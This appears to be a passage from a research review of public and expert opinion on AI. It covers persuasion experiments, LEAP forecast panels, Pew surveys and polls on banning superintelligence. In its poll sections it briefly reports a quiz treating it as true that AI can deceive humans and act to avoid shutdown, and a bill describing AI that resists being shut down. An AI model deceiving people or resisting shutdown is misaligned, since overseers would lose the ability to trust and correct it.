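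This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2018 survey, in which Americans gave 2026 as the date by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving. If they had really believed that, they should have found a 2026 forecast easy to accept and a 2060 forecast reassuring. Instead, the 2060 forecast raised worry, which is further reason to think that the early dates came largely from the answer scale and vague terms.

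Other explanations are possible. People may see no point in worrying about something that is too close to prevent, or a date of 2060 may make them think of their children's careers. Menon and Zhang did not measure how credible readers found each forecast. Attributing the same date to more and less trusted experts would help separate these explanations.

### Showing people AI at work

Few experiments have shown people real AI doing real work. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest one, an unpublished 2025 study by Anelli and colleagues. Workers watched videos of a language model performing their own occupation's most frequent core task. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution.

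Other experiments mix a demonstration with a message. *Labor as Capital* describes an experiment with 1,039 American workers, some of whom watched a short video of AI models dealing with customers, doing administrative work and drafting presentations. The video also emphasized that such models can learn from data collected at work, so its effects can't be attributed to AI's abilities alone. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed 2,000 American and British managers a video summarizing evidence on productivity, a video summarizing evidence on job displacement, or a placebo video. The placebo helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of watching any video, but a summary of research is closer to an argument than to a demonstration.

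These experiments concern work, so their results may not carry over to superhuman AI. The earlier experiment with AI paintings gives some reason for caution, because seeing the paintings may have raised people's opinion of the system as an artist without making it seem more intelligent.

### How long the effects last

In the largest experiment, run in October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictional politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, the groups no longer differed.

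The follow-up could have missed a small lasting effect. With about 750 people in each group, only differences of about 5 points or more would stand out from chance, so the 6.7-point effect could have halved and gone undetected. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys, and may have weakened the effect of a short text about AI.

Larger studies of persuasion on other topics also suggest that most of the effect fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 points at first, but the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long the effects it found lasted, but cited research suggesting that about half of such effects persist.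 If its 6.8-point rise faded as much as the effect of the AI conversations, about one point would remain.

A single exposure is a poor model of public debate, because people who repeatedly see similar warnings may retain more of the effect than people who read one article for a survey.

### Worry without action

Campaigners usually want to change what people do or support, and making people worry doesn't reliably do that. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, worry rose but policy preferences did not change. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. So people can want AI regulated without fearing extinction, and a campaign that makes them more afraid may gain little extra support.

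In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns should talk about jobs, relationships and mental health rather than extinction, because extinction warnings haven't produced lasting mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI policy, so they have a practical interest in the answer, as do Soares and the Existential Risk Observatory. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since headlines about extinction can change people's beliefs without making them act.

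Surveys can greatly overstate how many people will act on their views about AI. When Battiston and colleagues asked people whether they would sign a petition about AI and automation, almost 43% said yes, but only about 3% of the sample signed the real petition when offered a link at the end of the survey.

### Which studies can establish what

The table ranks the main studies by how well they can show that a message caused a change in belief, starting with the strongest.

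| Study | Comparison | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Random group with no statement | Political statements change policy views at first; large effects don't last two months |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Random group with no headlines | Extinction headlines slightly raise belief that AI could cause catastrophe |
| Menon and Zhang | Random group with no forecast | Job-loss forecasts raise worry; earlier dates don't clearly raise it more |
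| Chen and colleagues | Random group with no video | A short video can change beliefs about AI's mental capacities |
| Hou and colleagues, on catastrophe | Same 97 people beforehand | Answers about AI's effect on society become more negative after alarming articles |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Same 500 people beforehand | Extinction estimates rise straight after a video or article |
| Kestin and Soares | Same 89 people beforehand | Some people who chose to attend a talk gave higher estimates after it |
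| Wilson | None | Readers say that an article made them more concerned |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Chen and colleagues repeated their main result. Menon and Zhang did not, but they had a much larger sample and asked about a belief closer to the public debate.

### Persuasion and learning

A message persuades people if it changes their beliefs, but they learn from it only if it gives them good reason to move closer to the truth. Even a perfect experiment can't distinguish persuasion from learning without some outside standard. For example, at most one of Menon and Zhang's three forecast dates could be right, so if all three had been equally convincing, most readers would have ended up with a wrong date.

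The participants' resistance to the 2026 forecast looks sensible in hindsight. The text described AI that could replace a wide range of workers, including teachers and nurses, and no such AI exists in December 2026, so participants who ignored the forecast were closer to the truth.

Greater confidence isn't a sign of learning either. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they took as evidence that beliefs had really changed. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, watching any of the three videos raised people's average confidence in their answers from 4.47 to 4.95 out of seven, even though the videos gave very different impressions of AI. People probably had the most to learn from the video explaining next-word prediction, since only 24% of Battiston and colleagues' control group knew that language models work by prediction.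 That video raised people's confidence but didn't change which mental capacities they attributed to AI.

Beliefs about extinction can be compared only with the opinions of people who know more, and those opinions may be wrong. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience started far above both figures and moved further away, although its question assumed that companies would face little outside interference. The Existential Risk Observatory's participants moved from slightly below the researchers' mean to slightly above it, but their question covered only extinction within a century.

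Before the Harvard talk, newcomers to the subject and self-described experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the average was 12 points higher among the 15 people who had known a little about the arguments, and 4 points lower among the ten experts. The experts' fall means little, because there were so few of them and only two changed their answer. But if the newcomers had simply been learning what the experts already knew, we would expect their estimates to have stayed close to the experts'.

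## The public and experts asked the same questions

To judge whether the public reacts to AI too little or too much, researchers need informed people to answer the same questions at about the same time. Two American projects have done this. Pew Research Center surveyed the public and AI experts in parallel in 2024, and since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. Experts expect faster AI progress than the public does and are much more positive about it, but they also think a major AI disaster is more likely. On the few questions with early results, all groups have tended to underestimate AI.

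### Pew's two surveys

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The growing use of AI in daily life made 47% of experts and 11% of the public more excited than concerned, and 15% of experts and 51% of the public more concerned than excited.

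Pew's public sample is strong. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by choosing home addresses at random. Experts are harder to sample because nobody has a complete list of them. Pew listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. It emailed those who seemed to live in the United States. The 1,013 who took part confirmed that they lived there and that their work related to AI. Without a complete list of experts, Pew couldn't weight the answers, so they represent only the experts who replied.

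The experts in this survey are people who have presented work on AI at a conference, which doesn't require skill at predicting AI's effects on a country. Someone who builds software for reading X-rays may know little about labor markets. People who think AI will do great harm are also less likely to choose a career in it, which may explain some of the experts' optimism.

Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect. The figure for all experts was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, so the gender imbalance explains 6 or 7 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public.

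The difference between male and female experts is also a reason to doubt that knowing more about AI is enough to make people optimistic. Women who present papers at AI conferences were much more positive than women in general (12%), but 27 points less positive than their male colleagues. Women may work in different parts of the field, such as ethics, where people see more of what goes wrong.

### Facts and who gains

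Two people can agree completely about what AI will do and still disagree about whether its effect is positive. Suppose an AI engineer and a call center worker both expect AI to make the country 10% richer and to replace most call center workers. The engineer may call that effect positive and the worker may call it negative, without either being wrong.

Pew asked whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm respondents personally. Among experts, 76% expected benefit and 15% expected harm. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and a third weren't sure. This gap doesn't have to be a disagreement about facts. Both groups could be right about themselves, because AI experts have skills that employers want more of as AI spreads.

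Jobs are a more factual matter, since the number of jobs in 20 years' time will be the same for everyone. 64% of the public expected AI to reduce it, compared with 39% of experts. But the public wasn't simply gloomier. 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and about three quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. The public was more likely than experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. Experts may have been thinking about driverless vehicles, while the public may have been thinking about chatbots and generated songs. (Between 13% and 26% of the public weren't sure, depending on the job, which holds down all of the public's figures.)

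Experts shared some of the public's doubts about AI. Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to be good for elections. Similar shares of experts (70%) and the public (66%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The groups differed much more on job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts, and on people losing touch with one another, which highly concerned 57% of the public and 37% of experts.

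Those results suggest that the two groups see many of the same faults in AI but weigh them differently against its benefits. Experts' trust also seems to depend on where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. This kind of trust depends partly on facts about the companies and partly on whose interests a person shares.

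Self-interest can't fully explain optimism about AI, though. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Most superforecasters earned that name by predicting world politics, so they have less to gain from AI than the people who build it.

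Pew and the institute got almost the same figures for experts, but the institute's public sample was 25 points more positive than Pew's. Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", which lowers the positive share. The institute's sample also consisted largely of people who like taking part in research and had already spent many hours thinking about AI, so their feelings about AI are a poor guide to the country's, though their forecasts are useful. The institute's survey was later, but that can't explain the gap because Americans had become more negative about AI between the two surveys.

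### How the expert panel works

The institute calls its project the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe who took part in the first three surveys:

- **339 experts.** They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.
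- **60 superforecasters.** Most of them had finished in the top 2% in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran.
- **About 1,400 members of the public.** The institute recruited most of them from people who had worked hard on its earlier online studies, and weighted their answers to match the American population.

The experts who took part differed from the full group the institute invited. Ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and that takes AI risk seriously, were twice as common among participants (28%) as among those invited (14%). Employees of leading AI companies were less willing to join, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of participants. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed.

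For most quantities, panelists give three numbers. When the institute asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would be below 9%, an even chance that it would be below 18% and a one-in-four chance that it would be above 28%. The institute first shows everyone background information and the current value, and asks them to explain their forecasts in writing. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, experts 44 and the public 29, whereas Pew aims for surveys that take 10 to 15 minutes.

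The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules, such as the Brier score, that reward people for giving their true beliefs. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. If they say 30%, their average Brier score will be 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If they say 10% to sound skeptical, or 50% to be safe, it will be 0.25, which is worse. Most opinion polls offer no such reward, so respondents lose nothing by using a question to express how they feel about AI companies.

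### Faster progress and more disasters

Murphy and colleagues compared experts with the public on 68 forecasts in which a higher or earlier answer clearly meant more AI progress. Experts expected significantly more progress than the public on 71% of them, and the public expected significantly more than experts on 21%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the rest.

Members of both groups disagree a great deal among themselves. Murphy and colleagues put the typical gap between the groups at 16%. If there were no ties, this would mean that a randomly chosen expert expected more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public 58% of the time, and less progress 42% of the time. Someone who knew only that a forecaster expected rapid progress would learn little about whether that forecaster was an expert.

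The table gives each group's median forecast on five questions from four surveys. The question about disasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June 2026.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, end of 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
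| Year AI succeeds on 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI does with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The answers about disasters are the most surprising, given how worried Americans are about AI. The public gave a major disaster about half the probability that experts and superforecasters did. Experts most often expected one to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems. Experts in Pew's survey and in LEAP were also more positive about AI than the public, so they seem to expect larger effects, both good and bad. Many members of the public seem to dislike AI without expecting it to change much.

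The latest published survey, from June and July 2026, covers benefits, and its results are consistent with these findings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress until 2030. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 after slow AI progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. The public also expected fewer deaths after rapid progress, but its two forecasts differed less.

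Most groups nevertheless expected life satisfaction to stay nearly flat, rising from 5.4 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. People who accept the same forecasts could therefore disagree on Pew's question about whether AI will have a positive effect, answering yes if they judge a country by its health and income, or that AI will make little difference if they judge it by how satisfied people are.

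Experts are more optimistic than the public about some of AI's effects on daily life, but not all. In the spring 2026 survey, 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems. But similar shares of both groups, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public, thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### From too early to too late

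In 2018, the American public expected human-level AI more than 30 years earlier than researchers did. In LEAP, the public usually gives later dates and lower numbers than experts. The questions differ, but it would still be odd for the public to have gone from extreme optimism to caution during eight years in which AI improved enormously.

How each survey asks its questions can explain much of this. In 2018 many respondents seem to have picked a probability near the middle of the scale. LEAP's respondents see the current figure before they answer, so someone with no particular view is likely to add a little to that figure. This produces a low forecast if the technology is growing quickly.

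The public's forecasts are consistent with this. In summer 2025, the best AI model had solved 19% of the problems on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The public expected 27% by the end of 2025, 38% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2030. Experts gave a similar forecast for 2025, at 31%, but expected 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public also expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of sales in 2027 than experts did (2.5% against 1.6%), but a much smaller share in 2040.

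A starting figure can mislead experts too. The institute's question told both experts and the public that AI assisted about 2% of work hours, but a later version of the study behind that number gave roughly 4%. If panelists had seen 4%, the experts' estimate of 18% and the public's estimate of 10% would probably both have been higher.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies with those who hadn't, and neither group consistently expected more progress. The type of expert also made little difference. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 7.8% were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. So people who work for AI companies did not forecast noticeably faster progress than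 economists.

### Predicting the panel instead of the world

In one of the panel's best-known results, by contrast, the public's figure for rapid AI progress was slightly higher than the experts', at 26% against 23%. The institute had described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI in 2030, and asked what *percentage of LEAP's panelists* would choose the rapid one in 2030. Its report originally misstated the 23% as the chance the average expert gave that the world would most resemble the rapid scenario.

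titotal, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed that these questions have different answers. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

A panelist who wants the best score should say 26% if the institute squares the errors, as titotal reports it does. If it used absolute errors instead, the best answer would be 10%, because that is the result four times out of five. The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 26% or 10%, depending on how the panelist reads the question and how the institute scores it.

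Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, most of which described the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Members of the public probably misread it at least as often. The 3-point difference between the groups is therefore almost no evidence of which group expects faster progress.

The institute accepted the point about wording and corrected both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about a vote on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but can agree on whether a forecast of the vote was right. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that panelist expects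 the group to conclude. titotal replied that one question can't do this, because a person who answers 50% may think the scenario has an even chance and that the panel will correctly agree on whether it happened, or may think the panelists will answer at random.

titotal's remedy is to ask people directly how likely each scenario is, and then ask a separate question about the panel for scoring. That would cost a few minutes and would tell readers what experts believe, which is what most of them want to know. Karger is right, however, that the mistake affects few of the report's findings. Experts' faster forecasts on FrontierMath, work hours and driverless cars don't depend on what anybody thinks the panel will say.

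Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no scenario to choose. That scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Reading three ambitious scenarios might also have raised everyone's expectations. After AI's results in mathematics and software in 2026, the worry that the scenarios were too ambitious applies more to robots than to office work.

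A similar question about AGI is easier to interpret, because it asks for the chance that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. The institute defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave this an 80% chance and expected it in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters gave the same chance but expected it in 2047.

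Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI won't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when 62.5% of the "if it happens" probability has passed, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Experts put half of that probability before 2050 and three quarters before 2065, so the date is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but a headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 overstates their confidence.

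### How far each group moved

LEAP is one of the few surveys that allow the size test, because it tracks both the public and informed forecasters. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

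Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the institute calculated each person's average. Among those who answered both times, the results were:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public moved in the same direction as the other groups, but only about a third as far as experts and less than a fifth as far as superforecasters. Three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved further up and 11% moved further down, so even members of the informed groups reacted differently to nine months of AI news.

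Chance could account for part of the difference. If individual changes followed a bell curve, with 74% within one level, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 levels. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice probably included about 50 superforecasters. The margin of error would then be roughly 0.25 levels for the superforecasters' change and 0.12 for the experts'. The public's change is clearly smaller than the superforecasters', but it is 0.13 levels smaller than the experts', which is near the limit of what chance would produce.

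The groups' different starting points don't explain why the public's beliefs moved so little. In summer 2025 experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8, and in spring 2026 they gave it 70%. By Bayes' rule, that is the right response to evidence that is about 1.4 times as likely if AI will be that important as if it won't. The public started at 43%, and the same evidence should have moved it to about 51%. An 8-point rise at that boundary alone would have raised the public's average by 0.08 levels, and any rise at other boundaries would have added to that. The actual rise across all boundaries was 0.07.

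The size test therefore suggests that the public reacted too weakly, although not by a huge amount. Ignorance of the news is a less likely explanation here than in an ordinary poll, because the institute's public participants had spent months answering questions about AI with up-to-date background information on the page. The average American had probably seen less of the evidence and may have changed their beliefs even less.

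### The first results on accuracy

In August 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% on the FrontierMath benchmark, already above the public's median forecast of 27% for the end of the year. The record can only go up, so the experts' forecast of 31% was certain to be at least as close as the public's. But the two forecasts were only 4 points apart, and one benchmark over a few months is weak evidence that experts forecast better.

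Everybody did much worse at forecasting METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given rate of success. When the spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. All three groups expected it to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result exceeded the public's median forecast for December almost eight months early.

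The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would have been right only if progress had nearly stopped in May, which it did not. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon reportedly did, it would have reached about 12 hours by early December. At half that rate, it would have reached about 6 hours. METR's November update uses longer tasks, so an exact comparison is difficult, but none of the three forecasts is close at any plausible rate of growth.

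The public's median forecasts for the horizon were 3 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037, which imply that it would double about every seven years. The experts' medians imply a doubling time of about three years, and the superforecasters' one to two years. These rates are rough, because medians from separate questions may come from different people, but all of them are much slower than the existing trend, and the public's is the slowest.

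A more famous surprise came in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

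Panelists interpreted the rules differently, and the interpretation affects whether the 2027 question is already settled. Some would count any real acceleration of human work, while others pointed to a requirement that AI's contribution be "likely not producible without AI". Many who gave low forecasts also noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. A proof from November 2026 would therefore come too late for 2027 if the question required the award, though it could count for 2030. If the question required only a proof, AI met the 2027 deadline about a year early.

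| Deadline | Median expert forecast | Brier score if the proof counts | Brier score if no solution counts by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Since the groups made similar forecasts, they will get similar scores however the rules are interpreted. The Riemann hypothesis question therefore can't show whether experts or the public forecast better. It can distinguish between individual experts, because the most confident tenth gave at least a 44.5% chance by 2027, which would earn a score of 0.31 or better if the question resolves yes. But a single event would be weak evidence that they are good forecasters.

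The panelists' reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Many skeptics argued that current AI models couldn't do creative mathematics, and several thought that a Millennium problem would need an entirely new kind of AI. Skeptics who argued this in summer 2025 had good evidence, since AI models were still solving fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. By late 2026 the argument was no longer tenable. Many of the optimists had relied on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, which panelists took to mean the one about the flow of fluids. The optimists were right to expect fast progress, but their reasons were partly about a different problem from the one AI helped to solve.

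Small details of the rules can matter just as much on other questions. In the 2026 survey on risks, experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, so someone who had correctly predicted swift government action would not yet get credit for it.

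### Are experts a good yardstick?

The size test assumes that informed forecasters respond to evidence about as they should, and their past forecasts offer a way to check this. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the questions, all of which had answers by mid-2025.

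Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did better than a sample of educated members of the public. That supports judging the public's beliefs against theirs. But Murphy and colleagues note that both groups significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025. Evidently, neither a record of good forecasts about elections and wars nor work in a relevant field prevents this mistake.

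Experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI will progress, so the public in LEAP, which started with lower forecasts and changed them less, was probably further from the truth about the pace of progress. The tournament's results give much less support to experts' views on whether AI's effects will be good, or on disasters decades away, because no one has yet scored forecasts of those.

The public's combined forecasts are also better than individual mistakes suggest. On ForecastBench, the institute's general test of forecasting, the median forecast of a public sample once ranked second only to that of superforecasters, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. When many people answer, errors in opposite directions cancel out, but they cancel much less when everyone starts from the same outdated figure. This may be why the public does better on general questions than on a technology whose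 performance doubles within months.

By October 2025 the public's median had dropped to 22nd on ForecastBench, because AI models had overtaken it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but he has publicly changed his mind, having written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, has been more guarded. It complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of an earlier survey on this subject had lost the full report's nuance.

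## Using polls to decide whether superhuman AI should be built

Even a perfect forecast of AI progress would not settle whether to build superhuman AI. Since 2025, campaigners who want to prohibit or delay it have cited polls as evidence that most Americans agree with them. Most Americans want strict rules for AI and want humans to stay in control of it, but support for a ban ranges from about a fifth to more than two thirds, depending largely on which other options the pollster offers.

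### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published its survey on October 19, 2025. A few days later it released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. The campaign treats public opinion as both an argument for a ban and a condition for lifting it.

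The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read two definitions. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts on a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project or a company's strategy. Superhuman AI meant systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including designing better AI. Respondents also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and then said how each kind of AI should be developed.

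| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the firm classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds the first two rows together and reports that 64% oppose developing superhuman AI unless it is proven safe. That is accurate, but the same answers could support the headline that half of Americans would accept superhuman AI if it were confirmed safe, while 30% never would.

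The institute also reports that only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", which is the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Another 11% wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo.

Some respondents seem to have misread the questions. When the firm asked whether potential human extinction was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 66% said good and 23% said bad. It is hard to believe that so many Americans consider extinction a poor reason to hold back. Many of them probably chose "very bad" because extinction would be very bad. If so, the survey understates how many people took that risk seriously.

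### Do people who know more want more caution?

Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about AI's current abilities. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI never developed or developed only once it was safe, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. The institute concluded that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards.

One problem with this conclusion is that the quiz asked whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. The correct answer to both was yes, so the score partly measures whether people have heard alarming things about AI. People who have are very likely to be more cautious.

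The second is careless answering. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the quiz and choose one of the two cautious answers less than half the time, because there were at least three others. Low scorers' answers look partly random. An immediate pause was their second most popular policy, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development.

People who *say* they know a lot about AI lean the other way. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who worked in AI. Some of the self-described experts may be overconfident, and people in the industry have careers at stake. But both groups may also know things that a 16-question quiz doesn't cover, so the survey can't establish what a better-informed public would want.

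### How the options change the majority

A year later, the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The earlier figure of 64% included people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, and it came from a survey of all adults rather than registered voters, so the drop to 58% doesn't show that opposition softened.

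In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it in a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 people. The bill probably gained support by describing superintelligent programs as able to both surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. Someone who would welcome a superhuman AI that people could reliably shut down could still support banning one that they couldn't.

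The clearest evidence that poll results depend on the options offered comes from a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that polls on AI. The survey asked people to choose between two policies at a time. They preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, until research proved it safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

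| Poll | What respondents chose or supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, over mandatory standards | 21% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never developing superhuman AI | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Opposing companies that build superintelligent AI | 58% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same temporary ban, over no regulation | 63% |
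| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% |

Most of these seemingly inconsistent results fit a simple ranking. Voters preferred standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and standards to no regulation (by 78% to 8%). A pollster who leaves out standards will therefore find a majority for a ban, and one who includes them will probably find a majority against it, even if both are honest.

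It is less clear what voters wanted when they chose standards. The question said the standards would have to stop AI from evading human control. If nobody knows how to guarantee that for superhuman AI, no company could meet the standards, and they would work as a ban. At least 48% of voters must have both preferred standards to a ban and agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. The 82% agreement figure is probably too high, since people tend to agree with statements, but the overlap would still be large. Many voters seem to want superhuman AI only if it is controllable. Whether that amounts to supporting a ban depends on whether anyone can guarantee control, a technical question few voters can answer.

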